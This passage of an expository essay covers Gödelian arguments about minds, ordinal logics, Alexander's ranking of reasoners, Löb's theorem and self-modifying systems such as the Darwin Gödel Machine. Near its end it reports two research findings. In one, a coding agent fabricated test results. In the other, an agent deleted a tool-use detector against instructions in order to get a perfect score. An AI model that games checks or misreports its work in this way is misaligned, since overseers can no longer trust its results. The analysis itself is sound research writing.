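Chalmers took this argument much more seriously. He decided that its mistake was to assume that we know our own methods to be sound, because that assumption leads to a contradiction even without F. His proof adapts a theorem of Martin Löb's, as Daryl McCullough, another commentator, had suggested.

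Suppose a reasoner who is certain that she is consistent considers a sentence G that means "I do not believe G", much like the sentence about the islander in Bringsjord's example. If she believed G, she would believe both that she believed it and that she didn't. Since she is certain that her beliefs never contradict each other, she concludes that she does not believe G. But that is what G states, so she now believes G and has contradicted herself.

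This reasoner need not be a computer, so the similar contradiction that Penrose reaches doesn't show that we are not computers. We can equally well give up the assumption that we know beyond doubt that our reasoning is sound.

Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it limits what it asserts. He imagined a reasoner that gives the correct verdict on every statement of the form "this computation never stops" and asserts nothing else. It can privately believe that its verdicts are sound without contradiction. This is a fair answer to the claim that such trust is always contradictory, but Penrose's reasoner is not a computer, as he says. The restriction would not protect a computer. If a computer produces the verdicts, "my verdicts never contradict each other" means that a search for a contradiction among them never stops, which is the kind of statement the restriction allows.

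Penrose therefore has to assume that human mathematicians can be infallibly certain that all their possible methods are sound. Anyone who thinks that people are machines will deny this. We trust the methods we have examined, but nobody has examined every method that people could in principle use. Penrose answers that mathematical errors can be corrected and that he is concerned with an ideal standard of proof, not with what individual mathematicians do. But the existence of an ideal standard does not show that people have the certainty of an ideal mathematician.

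The logician Solomon Feferman agreed with Penrose's conclusion. In *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, he called a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, since mathematicians find proofs through insight and not by searching mechanically through all possible proofs. But he wrote that the argument from Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen that view. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. In a preface to a collection of essays, the logician Roman Kossak reports that logicians have analysed Lucas's and Penrose's arguments thoroughly and rejected them.

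### Good's reply and the ordinals

I. J. Good had joined this dispute in a magazine article in 1965, the year of his paper on the ultraintelligent machine. His fuller reply to Lucas, *Human and Machine Logic* (Good, 1967), describes a game of one-upmanship between a person and a computer. The computer prints the theorems of a system F₀. The person writes down the Gödel sentence of F₀, which the computer will never print. If somebody adds that sentence to the computer's axioms, the person writes down the Gödel sentence of the new system F₁, and so on.

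The person wins every round, but Good calls the victory "a hollow one". Gödel's method of constructing each sentence is mechanical, so a second computer could take the person's place. Even the original computer, suitably programmed, could print all the sentences G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on.

The person has to find a Gödel sentence for the system that includes all of these to get ahead again. Tracking these steps requires ordinals, which extend the counting numbers to processes that continue after infinitely many steps. Gödel's sentence for a system is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, so logicians usually add that statement at each step.

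| Ordinal | System at that stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | Peano arithmetic |
| 1 | stage 0, plus "stage 0 is consistent" |
| 2 | stage 1, plus "stage 1 is consistent" |
| ω (omega) | everything in stages 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| ω + 1 | stage ω, plus "stage ω is consistent" |
| ω·2 | everything in stages ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on |
| ω² | everything in stages ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on |

Good illustrates the idea with an endless series of gods called Zeus, each of whom made the one before. Zeus-ω made the whole series of Zeuses with finite numbers, and Zeus-(ω + 1) made Zeus-ω.

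To write a program for one of these stages, you need a name for its ordinal from which the program can work out all the earlier stages. The names up to ω² follow an obvious pattern. After that come ω³, ω⁴ and eventually ω^ω, and each pattern runs out and you need a new one. No single program can generate names for all the ordinals that programs can describe. Lucas's defenders could therefore say that people will always be able to invent the next name, while any given machine will eventually reach an ordinal it can't name.

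Good answered that if they can describe how people invent the next name, somebody can program a machine to do the same, and if they can't, they have not made a case. He was happy to call this kind of counting "creative", but he believed that a well-written program could go as far as any person ever will. He did not prove that, but he showed that Gödel's theorem gives people no advantage. The step from a system to its Gödel sentence is equally easy for people and machines, and nobody has shown that people are better at naming ordinals. Lucas published a rejoinder in 1968, and Good replied the following year with "Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring".

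Good's one mistake was to write that a consistent system stays consistent when you add its Gödel sentence. Penrose later wrote the same thing, and Feferman gave a counterexample, which adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. The combined system is consistent because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But adding the statement that the combined system is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too. So a player in Good's game needs to start from a system that is more than merely consistent, and one with true axioms is enough.

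### Turing's ordinal logics

Alan Turing had studied this process nearly thirty years before Good. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1939) asked how much a mathematician could prove by extending a system repeatedly, through ω and beyond, and whether this would overcome the incompleteness that Gödel had found.

Turing proved that every true statement of one important kind is provable at stage ω + 1, provided that one chooses a suitable name for the ordinal. These statements have the form "every number has property R", where a computer can check any single number for R. Fermat's last theorem has this form. It states that xⁿ + yⁿ is never equal to zⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and a computer can check the combinations of x, y, z and n one at a time.

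This is less surprising than it sounds because the proof depends on a trick, which is easiest to see in a simplified version. We build a system of axioms, T, by going through the combinations in order. At each step, we add the next axiom of Peano arithmetic. If the combination is a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, we also add the axiom 0 = 1.

If Fermat's last theorem is true, the axiom 0 = 1 never appears, and T is just Peano arithmetic described in a strange way. If the theorem is false, T is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can prove that any counterexample would make T inconsistent. So if you add the axiom "T is consistent" to Peano arithmetic, you can deduce that there are no counterexamples, which proves Fermat's last theorem.

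Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s. A mathematician in 1939 could have written down T and the two-line proof, but the proof would not have convinced anyone, because the mathematician would have needed to know already that Fermat's last theorem was true to know that T was Peano arithmetic and therefore safe to call consistent. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) makes this point about Turing's proof and Feferman's later, much harder one.

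The simplified version needs only one new axiom. Turing's version goes up to ω + 1 because his rules allow a strange description only at stages such as ω, which collect infinitely many earlier ones. *Re: Progressions of theories*, a 2003 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, explains that the proof does not use the infinitely many consistency statements added on the way to ω + 1.

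Turing hoped for a similar result about more complicated statements, such as "for every number x there is a number y such that...". Feferman showed in 1962 that adding consistency statements is not enough for this. But if each stage adds a stronger principle, roughly that whatever the previous stage proves about each number is true, then every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage. This result, too, depends on the choice of names for the ordinals. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger explain in *Feferman Completeness* that, for a related sequence, what a stage proves depends on how the ordinal is presented as well as on its size.

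Height in such a hierarchy is therefore a poor measure of a reasoner, because we can infer almost nothing from it about which theorems the reasoner can prove. Two systems can both be at stage ω + 1 even though one proves Fermat's last theorem from a cleverly chosen description and the other proves very little beyond Peano arithmetic.

Height is more informative if everyone uses the same natural names for ordinals. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic by using induction along the ordinals up to ε₀ (epsilon-zero), which comes after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. With the usual names, Peano arithmetic can justify this kind of induction up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. Logicians therefore use ε₀ to measure its strength, and have found corresponding ordinals for many other systems.

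### Alexander's ranking of idealised reasoners

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, turned this kind of measurement into a definition of intelligence. Alexander, who worked at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, names ordinals with programs that print other programs:

| Program | Ordinal it names |
|---|---|
| A: stop at once | 0 |
| B: print A, then stop | 1 |
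| C: print B, then stop | 2 |
| D: print A, B, C and so on for ever | ω |
| E: print D, then stop | ω + 1 |

A program is an ordinal name if everything it prints is an ordinal name. Program A qualifies because it prints nothing. A program names the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals named by its output. Therefore, no program can print exactly the set of all ordinal names. Such a program would itself be an ordinal name, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would then be larger than itself.

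Suppose a machine is shut in an empty room and told to list forever the mathematical facts it knows. Alexander defines the machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a name. The machine must know that a program is an ordinal name, not just print the program. A machine that can recognise only A, B, C and their finite successors has intelligence ω. If it also recognises D, it can wrap D in further print commands to name ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and its intelligence is at least ω·2.

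If intelligence is measured in ordinals, Chalmers's chain of machines could keep improving for ever and still stay below a fixed level. On an ordinary numerical scale, repeated gains of at least one point eventually pass every level, but machines with intelligence ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on would never reach ω·2. Alexander gives the example of a master machine that designs better and better machines while deliberately keeping every one below itself.

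His main theorem concerns a machine X that knows the code of another machine Y and also knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y claims to know is true. The proof has four steps:

1. X uses Y's code to write a program P that prints every ordinal name that Y would ever list.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints really is an ordinal name.
3. By definition, P is then an ordinal name too, and X knows this.
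4. P's ordinal is the smallest one larger than all those Y can name, which is exactly Y's intelligence. X can name that ordinal, so X's intelligence is higher.

For example, if Y's intelligence is ω, P prints the names of all the finite ordinals, so P names ω. It doesn't matter how slowly Y runs, because X never has to run it. X only has to insert Y's code into another program and reason about the result.

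It follows that X cannot build a truthful machine Y that is more intelligent than itself while knowing both Y's code and that Y is truthful. The same applies if X rewrites itself and Y is the new version. Choosing Y's design at random does not help, because X can know that the result will be truthful only if it knows this of every design it might choose, and it then ranks above them all. X cannot even make an exact copy of itself and know that the copy is truthful, because it would then rank above itself.

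Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. So a line of truthful machines must also end if each machine makes the next one alone, knows its code and knows that it is truthful. In 2019 Alexander considered this evidence against an intelligence explosion. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander 2020) compares it with the biological principle, named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, that no line of organisms can continue for ever by self-fertilisation alone.

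The line can still be extremely long. A machine with intelligence ω² could have an offspring at ω·1,000,000, whose offspring is at ω·999,999, and so on for a million generations, far more than the 49 in the earlier example of Chalmers's chain. The fact that the line eventually ends therefore matters much less than the claim that each generation ranks below the one before.

Alexander also found a way around the theorem. Suppose X and X′ each write half of Y's code and keep that half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither knows all of its code, so Y may rank above both. But if a single machine built both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would have to rank below that machine.

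Trust matters more than secrecy in this example. X relies on work by X′ that it has not checked, much as a student relies on a textbook. A machine that accepts true information from outside can end up knowing things it could never have proved from what it knew before.

### What the ranking leaves out

Alexander accepts that an agent could be good at solving problems but poor at naming ordinals, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better term than "intelligence". He still thinks that naming large ordinals requires pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise, because every method of naming them eventually has to be replaced. He compares the ordinals to a ladder that no machine can climb to the top, whereas a program designed for a particular intelligence test could get a perfect score on that test.

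This is a reasonable defence if the machine has to discover the names for itself. But the definition depends only on what the machine knows, not on how it found out. If somebody gives a simple program the true axiom that a complicated program is an ordinal name, the simple program may outrank a machine that worked out a slightly smaller ordinal on its own.

The ranking also does not reflect most of mathematics. Proof theorists rank formal systems by a closely related ordinal, and Georg Kreisel showed that adding any true statement of arithmetic as an axiom leaves that ordinal unchanged. The ordinal of Peano arithmetic is ε₀, and it would still be ε₀ if we added Fermat's last theorem or the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By this measure, a machine that knew every truth of arithmetic might rank no higher than one that knew only the basic axioms.

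Speed doesn't count either. Alexander notes that an offspring could be so fast that its maker could never keep up, and could be better at solving practical problems. The maker's superiority may appear only after an eternity of listing theorems, while people who worry about an intelligence explosion mostly want to know what machines will be able to do in the next few years or decades.

The theorem is more useful as a result about trust. It shows that there can be no endless line of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next. This holds even if one rejects Alexander's definition of intelligence, because the result doesn't involve intelligence. A machine can have complete mathematical certainty about its successors only if it knows something that they do not.

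### Which assumptions hold for trained systems

Alexander's theorem applies to idealised machines, while today's AI systems are neural networks trained on data. Some of the theorem's main assumptions fit these systems much better than others.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Does it hold for trained systems? |
|---|---|---|
| The offspring is perfectly truthful about mathematics | Everything it lists must really be an ordinal name | No, they sometimes make mathematical mistakes |
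| The maker knows that the offspring is truthful | The maker must know that P is an ordinal name | No, tests provide evidence but not certainty |
| The maker knows the offspring's full code | The maker must be able to write P | Largely, once training has ended |
| Both have unlimited time and draw every logical conclusion | The maker must complete the reasoning, and the ranking covers everything either could ever list | No |
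| Neither learns from the world | The ranking must stay fixed | No |

The code of a large network can be known even though nobody understands in detail how the network works, and the theorem doesn't require such understanding. A developer has the network's weights in a file and could in principle insert them into a program that runs the network and collects the ordinals it names. A machine that trained its own successor could do the same with the successor's weights. The assumption that the code is known fails only before training ends, when nobody knows what the weights will be.

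Truthfulness is a much bigger problem. If a network wrongly labels some program an ordinal name, the program that collects its outputs is not an ordinal name either, and the proof fails. An attached proof assistant could block any output that lacks a formal proof. But the combined system would then be limited to what follows from the proof assistant's axioms, and its maker could be certain of its truthfulness only by assuming that those axioms are sound.

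Alexander considers machines that learn. He argues that at any moment the offspring will have made only finitely many observations, so we could tell the maker about them and then compare the two machines. The theorem still holds, but it now applies to a maker that has been given the offspring's observations. An intelligence explosion needs the offspring, with everything it has learned, to surpass the maker as it was when it built the offspring. The offspring could easily do that if it read a library that its maker never saw.

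The most important assumption for Good's process is that the maker is certain its successor is truthful. Alexander argues that a machine designing an intelligent successor will ensure that it believes no mathematical falsehoods, and will therefore presumably know that it is truthful. But a machine can build a truthful successor without being able to prove that it is truthful. Suppose that q is an ordinal name for an ordinal larger than any that X can name, but that X does not know this. If X copies its own code and adds the axiom "q is an ordinal name", the new machine will be truthful if X is, and it will rank above X. X takes a risk in doing this, because if q were not an ordinal name, the new machine would believe a falsehood.

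Human engineers take this kind of risk whenever they train a new AI system, because they cannot prove that it will be truthful and rely on tests when deciding whether to release it. Alexander's theorem does not prevent machines from surpassing makers who take this risk.

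## Self-improvement by proof and self-improvement by testing

Alexander's theorem limits only makers that are certain about their successors. A machine could require that certainty and change itself only after proving that the change is good, or it could try changes and keep the ones that work. Programs that improve themselves by testing already exist, but machines that require proof are still almost entirely theoretical.

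### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, named the machine after Gödel because its proofs are about the program that is searching for them, much as Gödel's sentence is about itself.

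The initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory and what it costs
- the initial program itself
- the environment, or at least the range of ways it might behave
- the goal, as a formula for utility, such as the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

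In one sample axiom, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The program can contain a description of itself without circularity, because a program can include instructions for printing its own code.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what is now in the machine's memory.
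2. Alongside its proof, a small program can write a candidate rewrite, which is code that would change the machine.
3. If the proof ends with the statement that switching to the candidate at time t has higher utility than continuing to search, the machine waits until t and switches.
4. The candidate can overwrite everything except some memory that the hardware reserves, and whatever program results carries on from there.

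The comparison in step 3 prevents the machine from automatically adopting the first improvement it finds. Suppose that 100 hours remain and the machine earns 1 point an hour. Rewrite A would earn 2 points an hour but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would find a rewrite B that earns 3 points an hour after ten more hours, switching to A earns 200 points, while waiting for B earns 10 + 90 × 3, or 280. If its axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that switching to A is better, so it keeps searching. If A left the searcher intact, taking A first and B later would earn 20 + 270, or 290, and the machine could switch to A once it found the proof.

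Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", meaning that, by the stated utility, making it now is better than waiting for anything this searcher would find later. A rewrite can pass even if a much better one exists, for example if the searcher would need a million years to find the better one. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the machine needs axioms that are true. A consistent system can still prove false statements, as Feferman's counterexample to Good and Penrose shows.

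Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove from its axioms. He does not think this should worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". That is hard to accept, since programmers improve software every day by running it and measuring the result.

The other limit is how long the search takes. The searcher divides its time among the proof-writing programs according to their length. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10²⁰. Even if it needs only a thousand steps to write its proof, the search takes roughly 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that his search has the best possible order of complexity, but this kind of optimality ignores constant factors, and here the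 constant is 10²⁰. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find the proof for that rewrite using the original searcher.

He answers that some useful proofs are short, because the machine only has to show which of two utilities is greater, without calculating either. Suppose the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that brings no reward, and the axioms state that pressing a lever always brings one. A short proof then shows that the machine should skip the set-up and press the lever. But in this example the axioms already state what the lever does. Nobody knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove that a new editing tool will help a language model fix bugs.

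### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A rewritten machine may rewrite itself again. To show that the first rewrite is good, the machine has to show that later ones will be good too, although it has not seen the proofs that will justify them. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks the argument that the later rewrites will be good because the machine's successor will act only on proofs and whatever the machine's formal system proves is true.

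Let F be a formal system that contains basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if F proves "if F proves P, then P", then F already proves P. A short derivation uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves P, then P".
2. Let F* be F with the extra axiom "P is false". Then F* proves that F does not prove P.
3. If F* were inconsistent, the assumption that P is false would lead to a contradiction, so F would prove P. F* can follow this reasoning, and since it has proved that F does not prove P, it proves that F* is consistent.
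4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, so F* is inconsistent.
5. F therefore proves P.

Suppose an agent that reasons in F runs a chemical plant. It is designing a successor that will open a valve only after proving in F that this is safe. To approve the design in advance, the agent wants to prove "if F proves that opening valve 7 is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if F already proves that opening valve 7 is safe. The same applies to every other valve, so the agent would have to settle all the successor's decisions itself. F also cannot prove that all its theorems are true. If it did, it would prove "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

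The agent can still accept a finished proof from its successor, because it can check every line, but it can't approve the successor in advance merely because both use F. One way to avoid the problem is to keep a fixed proof checker that no generation may replace, but then later generations can't adopt stronger axioms.

The obstacle also affects Schmidhuber's machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher also makes later rewrites happen sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine cannot show that they are by appealing to the truth of its own theorems.

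Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that work on the same principles, so that the pattern repeats. They also required that the agent be unable to predict exactly what its successor will do, since otherwise the successor would hardly be more intelligent. They named this requirement after Vinge. The online entry *Vingean reflection* returns to the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers trusted it to try to win because they knew how it searched.

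Trust can pass from a stronger system to a weaker one. Let stage 0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each later stage add the principle that whatever the stage below proves is true. An agent at stage 5 can approve a successor at stage 4, which can approve one at stage 3, and so on. An agent at stage 0 can't approve a successor this way. Even a line of successors that starts at one of the infinite stages from the previous section must end, for the same reason as in Alexander's theorem.

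Each generation therefore reasons with weaker axioms than its maker, even if it is faster and better at everything else. This may matter little in practice, since a designer can allow for as many generations as necessary by starting with strong enough axioms, and Peano arithmetic is enough for most proofs about programs. But the need to weaken the axioms each time suggests that the account is missing something, since a sensible reasoner ought to be able to trust another whose axioms are as strong as its own.

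Trust that doesn't decline in this way can also fail. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, a line of agents must make sure that one of them eventually presses a button. Each agent may leave the button to its successor if it can prove that some agent will press it. The agent knows that its successor will either press the button or prove that another agent will, and it trusts its successor's proofs. It therefore concludes that the button will be pressed and leaves it alone. Every agent reasons this way, so none of them ever presses the button.

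Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed this work in *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). They thought it unlikely that real agents would act only on formal proofs, but found no better formal model of abstract reasoning. In comments that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2016, MIRI reported that a project to build this kind of reflection in HOL, a proof assistant, had been "slow going".

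### Probability in place of proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, so it may not constrain an agent that accepts high probability instead. *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats each probability as a market price. The claim that a distant digit of π is 7 might trade at 0.1 until somebody can calculate the digit. The main condition is that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

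When prices meet this condition, the method eventually treats its later probabilities as reliable. Given that its future probability for a statement will be above 0.9, its present probability for that statement is also at least about 0.9. It also comes to assign a probability near 1 to its formal system containing no proof of a contradiction up to any length it can calculate, although it never proves that the system is consistent. This is close to what the agent with the valves needed. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no indication of how long that is, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theory also covers only beliefs and does not include an agent that chooses its successors.

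*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses the part about choice. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners. They study agents that maximise expected utility under "updateless" decision theories, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions, then for every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same behavior without any rewriting. The two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

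Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later self. An agent that chooses one action at a time does have to trust its later self, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, the agent chooses a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red the second time. The theorem for this kind of agent has to assume that such failures do not occur, which they call unjustifiable.

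These results also explain little about how a machine becomes more capable, because they describe agents that have no reason to change themselves. An intelligence explosion requires agents that find worthwhile changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's aim but does not require proofs. The system improves coding agents, which are language models combined with ordinary code that lets them run commands and edit files. An agent can also edit that code, so getting better at programming can make it better at improving itself.

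The system starts with an archive containing one agent, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats the following steps, producing 80 new agents in all:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chances, and having many working offspring lowers them.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
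3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the offspring on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the offspring can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The selection rule gives weak agents a real chance of becoming parents. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of its tasks and has none. This was useful, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

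On SWE-bench, which uses real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal when you pick the best of many agents by their scores on a small test. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high.

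Zhang and colleagues also ran three variants of the system to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always pick the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row matters most for Good's argument, because in that version the agents improve but the agent that modifies them stays the same. That version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so the recursive part of the process added about 11. There is also some direct evidence that better agents were better at modifying themselves, since 51.3% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes.

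The comparison is not quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while a run in which the first agent made all the changes cost around $10,000. The cheaper run might have improved a little more with a larger budget, although its progress had slowed early.

Many of the discoveries were sensible but familiar. Agents learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace one passage without rewriting the rest, and to have a model choose the best of several attempts. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent simple, so part of the gain came from adding tools that human designers already use.

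Some improvements carried over to other models much better than others. When the researchers replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the best Polyglot agent, with the same model, scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the first agent. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs that the improvements are general, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence for that.

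They also reported a case of cheating. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record to read, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its imaginary result, such as a set of passed tests, without running anything. The researchers gave the system the task of fixing this. They inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and counted it as an error if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but honest solution. Another disabled the detector and got a perfect score. It deleted the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

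Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's goal were the score, it could prove that removing the markers raises the score, and that rewrite would then be optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

### The successors and what they leave fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a high score on coding tasks will also be good at producing better agents. This assumption is a small-scale version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and it can be false. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Suppose that agent A scores 50% and its descendants average 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its descendants average 55%. If both have the same number of working offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks A nearly twice as often as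 B. A system that rates agents by their descendants would favor B. In Chalmers's notation, it tries to estimate G′, the ability of what an agent can build, without assuming that G′ follows from G, the agent's own ability.

Other projects change what the agent may rewrite. Live-SWE-Agent builds and revises its tools while working on a software problem. Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, alters its own code while that code is running. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Gödel Agent with a newer system, Hyperagents, because both can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents also share experience, so a useful discovery can spread beyond one line of descent.

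| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools and ways of working | the language model, the rule for choosing parents, the tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | the agent's tools and ways of working | the language model, the rule for choosing parents, the tests |
| Live-SWE-Agent | mainly its tools | the language model |
| Gödel Agent, Hyperagents | the agent's code and the procedure for modifying it | the language model, the tests |

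*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* remarks that a practical Gödel machine remained out of reach until language models became powerful enough. That is true of programs that rewrite themselves, but the new systems don't use the proofs that defined Schmidhuber's machine. They also leave the language model unchanged, though most of the agent's ability comes from it. Better tools help the agent use that ability, but the easy gains eventually run out. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting an agent rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this for future work because of the expense. AI companies already use models to help develop their successors, with people still involved.

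### Errors that carry over

So far, testing has been much more productive than proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine found dozens of workable changes to its own code in two weeks, and probably nobody could have proved in advance that any of them would help. Proof-based designs have produced theorems about self-improvement but no comparable list of improvements.

The case for proof is that small risks add up over many generations. If an agent passes 200 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 1.5%. That may be good enough for one program. But if each generation has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss and later generations inherit, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

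To bring the total risk down to 1%, each generation would need a risk of about 0.01%, and showing this by testing would take around 30,000 tests without a failure for each generation. For a billion changes, the risk per change would need to be about one in 100 billion, which no realistic amount of testing could establish. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the agent will meet, and a more capable agent will meet new ones. A proof covers every situation its axioms describe, including those nobody thought to test.

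This calculation is too pessimistic about some faults. If a change makes an agent worse at programming, its score falls and its descendants will probably lose out to other agents. An archive also lets people go back to an earlier version. The dangerous faults are those that don't lower the score, such as a weakened safeguard, and those that damage the tests, since all later decisions depend on those tests. Preventing the agent from accessing the tests gives some protection, but the agent that deleted the markers evaded a detector it could not see.

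Proof has a similar weakness, because an error in the axioms passes from one generation to the next. A machine with a false axiom about its environment could validly prove that a harmful change is good and then make it. As machines move into new areas, people will probably find it harder to write accurate axioms about the world than about software.

It may therefore make sense to prove less than Schmidhuber wanted. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems should have to supply a proof with each modification, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. For example, an agent might have to prove that its new code cannot switch off the activity log or open a network connection, while tests determine whether the agent programs any better. These proofs need accurate axioms about the software but not about the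 whole environment, and they don't have to show that the change is an improvement. Amin thinks progress in program verification and language models has made this more practical.

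## What AI systems can now do in formal mathematics

Mathematicians already combine trial and error with proof by pairing a language model with a proof assistant such as Lean. The model suggests a proof using whatever methods it has learned, and the proof assistant rejects it unless every step is valid. In the autumn of 2026, this combination produced proofs of several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

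Reports of these results tend to conflate four abilities: checking a proof, finding one, translating ordinary mathematics into a formal language, and choosing questions worth answering. Machines are much better at some of these than others.

### How a learned system works with Lean

Lean appeared in 2013, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how it spares mathematicians much of the checking and rechecking of their own work. Its kernel, which checks whether each step is valid, is an ordinary program written by people. The kernel does not learn or suggest steps, so a system that finds proofs needs another part to propose them.

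Suppose the goal is to prove that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. The axioms of Peano arithmetic give n + 0 = n directly, but they don't give this. An attempt might go as follows:

1. The model proposes rewriting 0 + n with the axiom x + 0 = x. Lean rejects the step, because 0 + n does not have the form x + 0.
2. The model proposes induction on n. Lean accepts and returns two smaller goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + Sk = Sk on the assumption that 0 + k = k.
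3. The model proposes the axiom x + 0 = x for the first goal, and Lean marks that goal as proved.
4. For the second goal, the model proposes the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y), which turns 0 + Sk into S(0 + k). The assumption turns this into Sk, and no goals remain.

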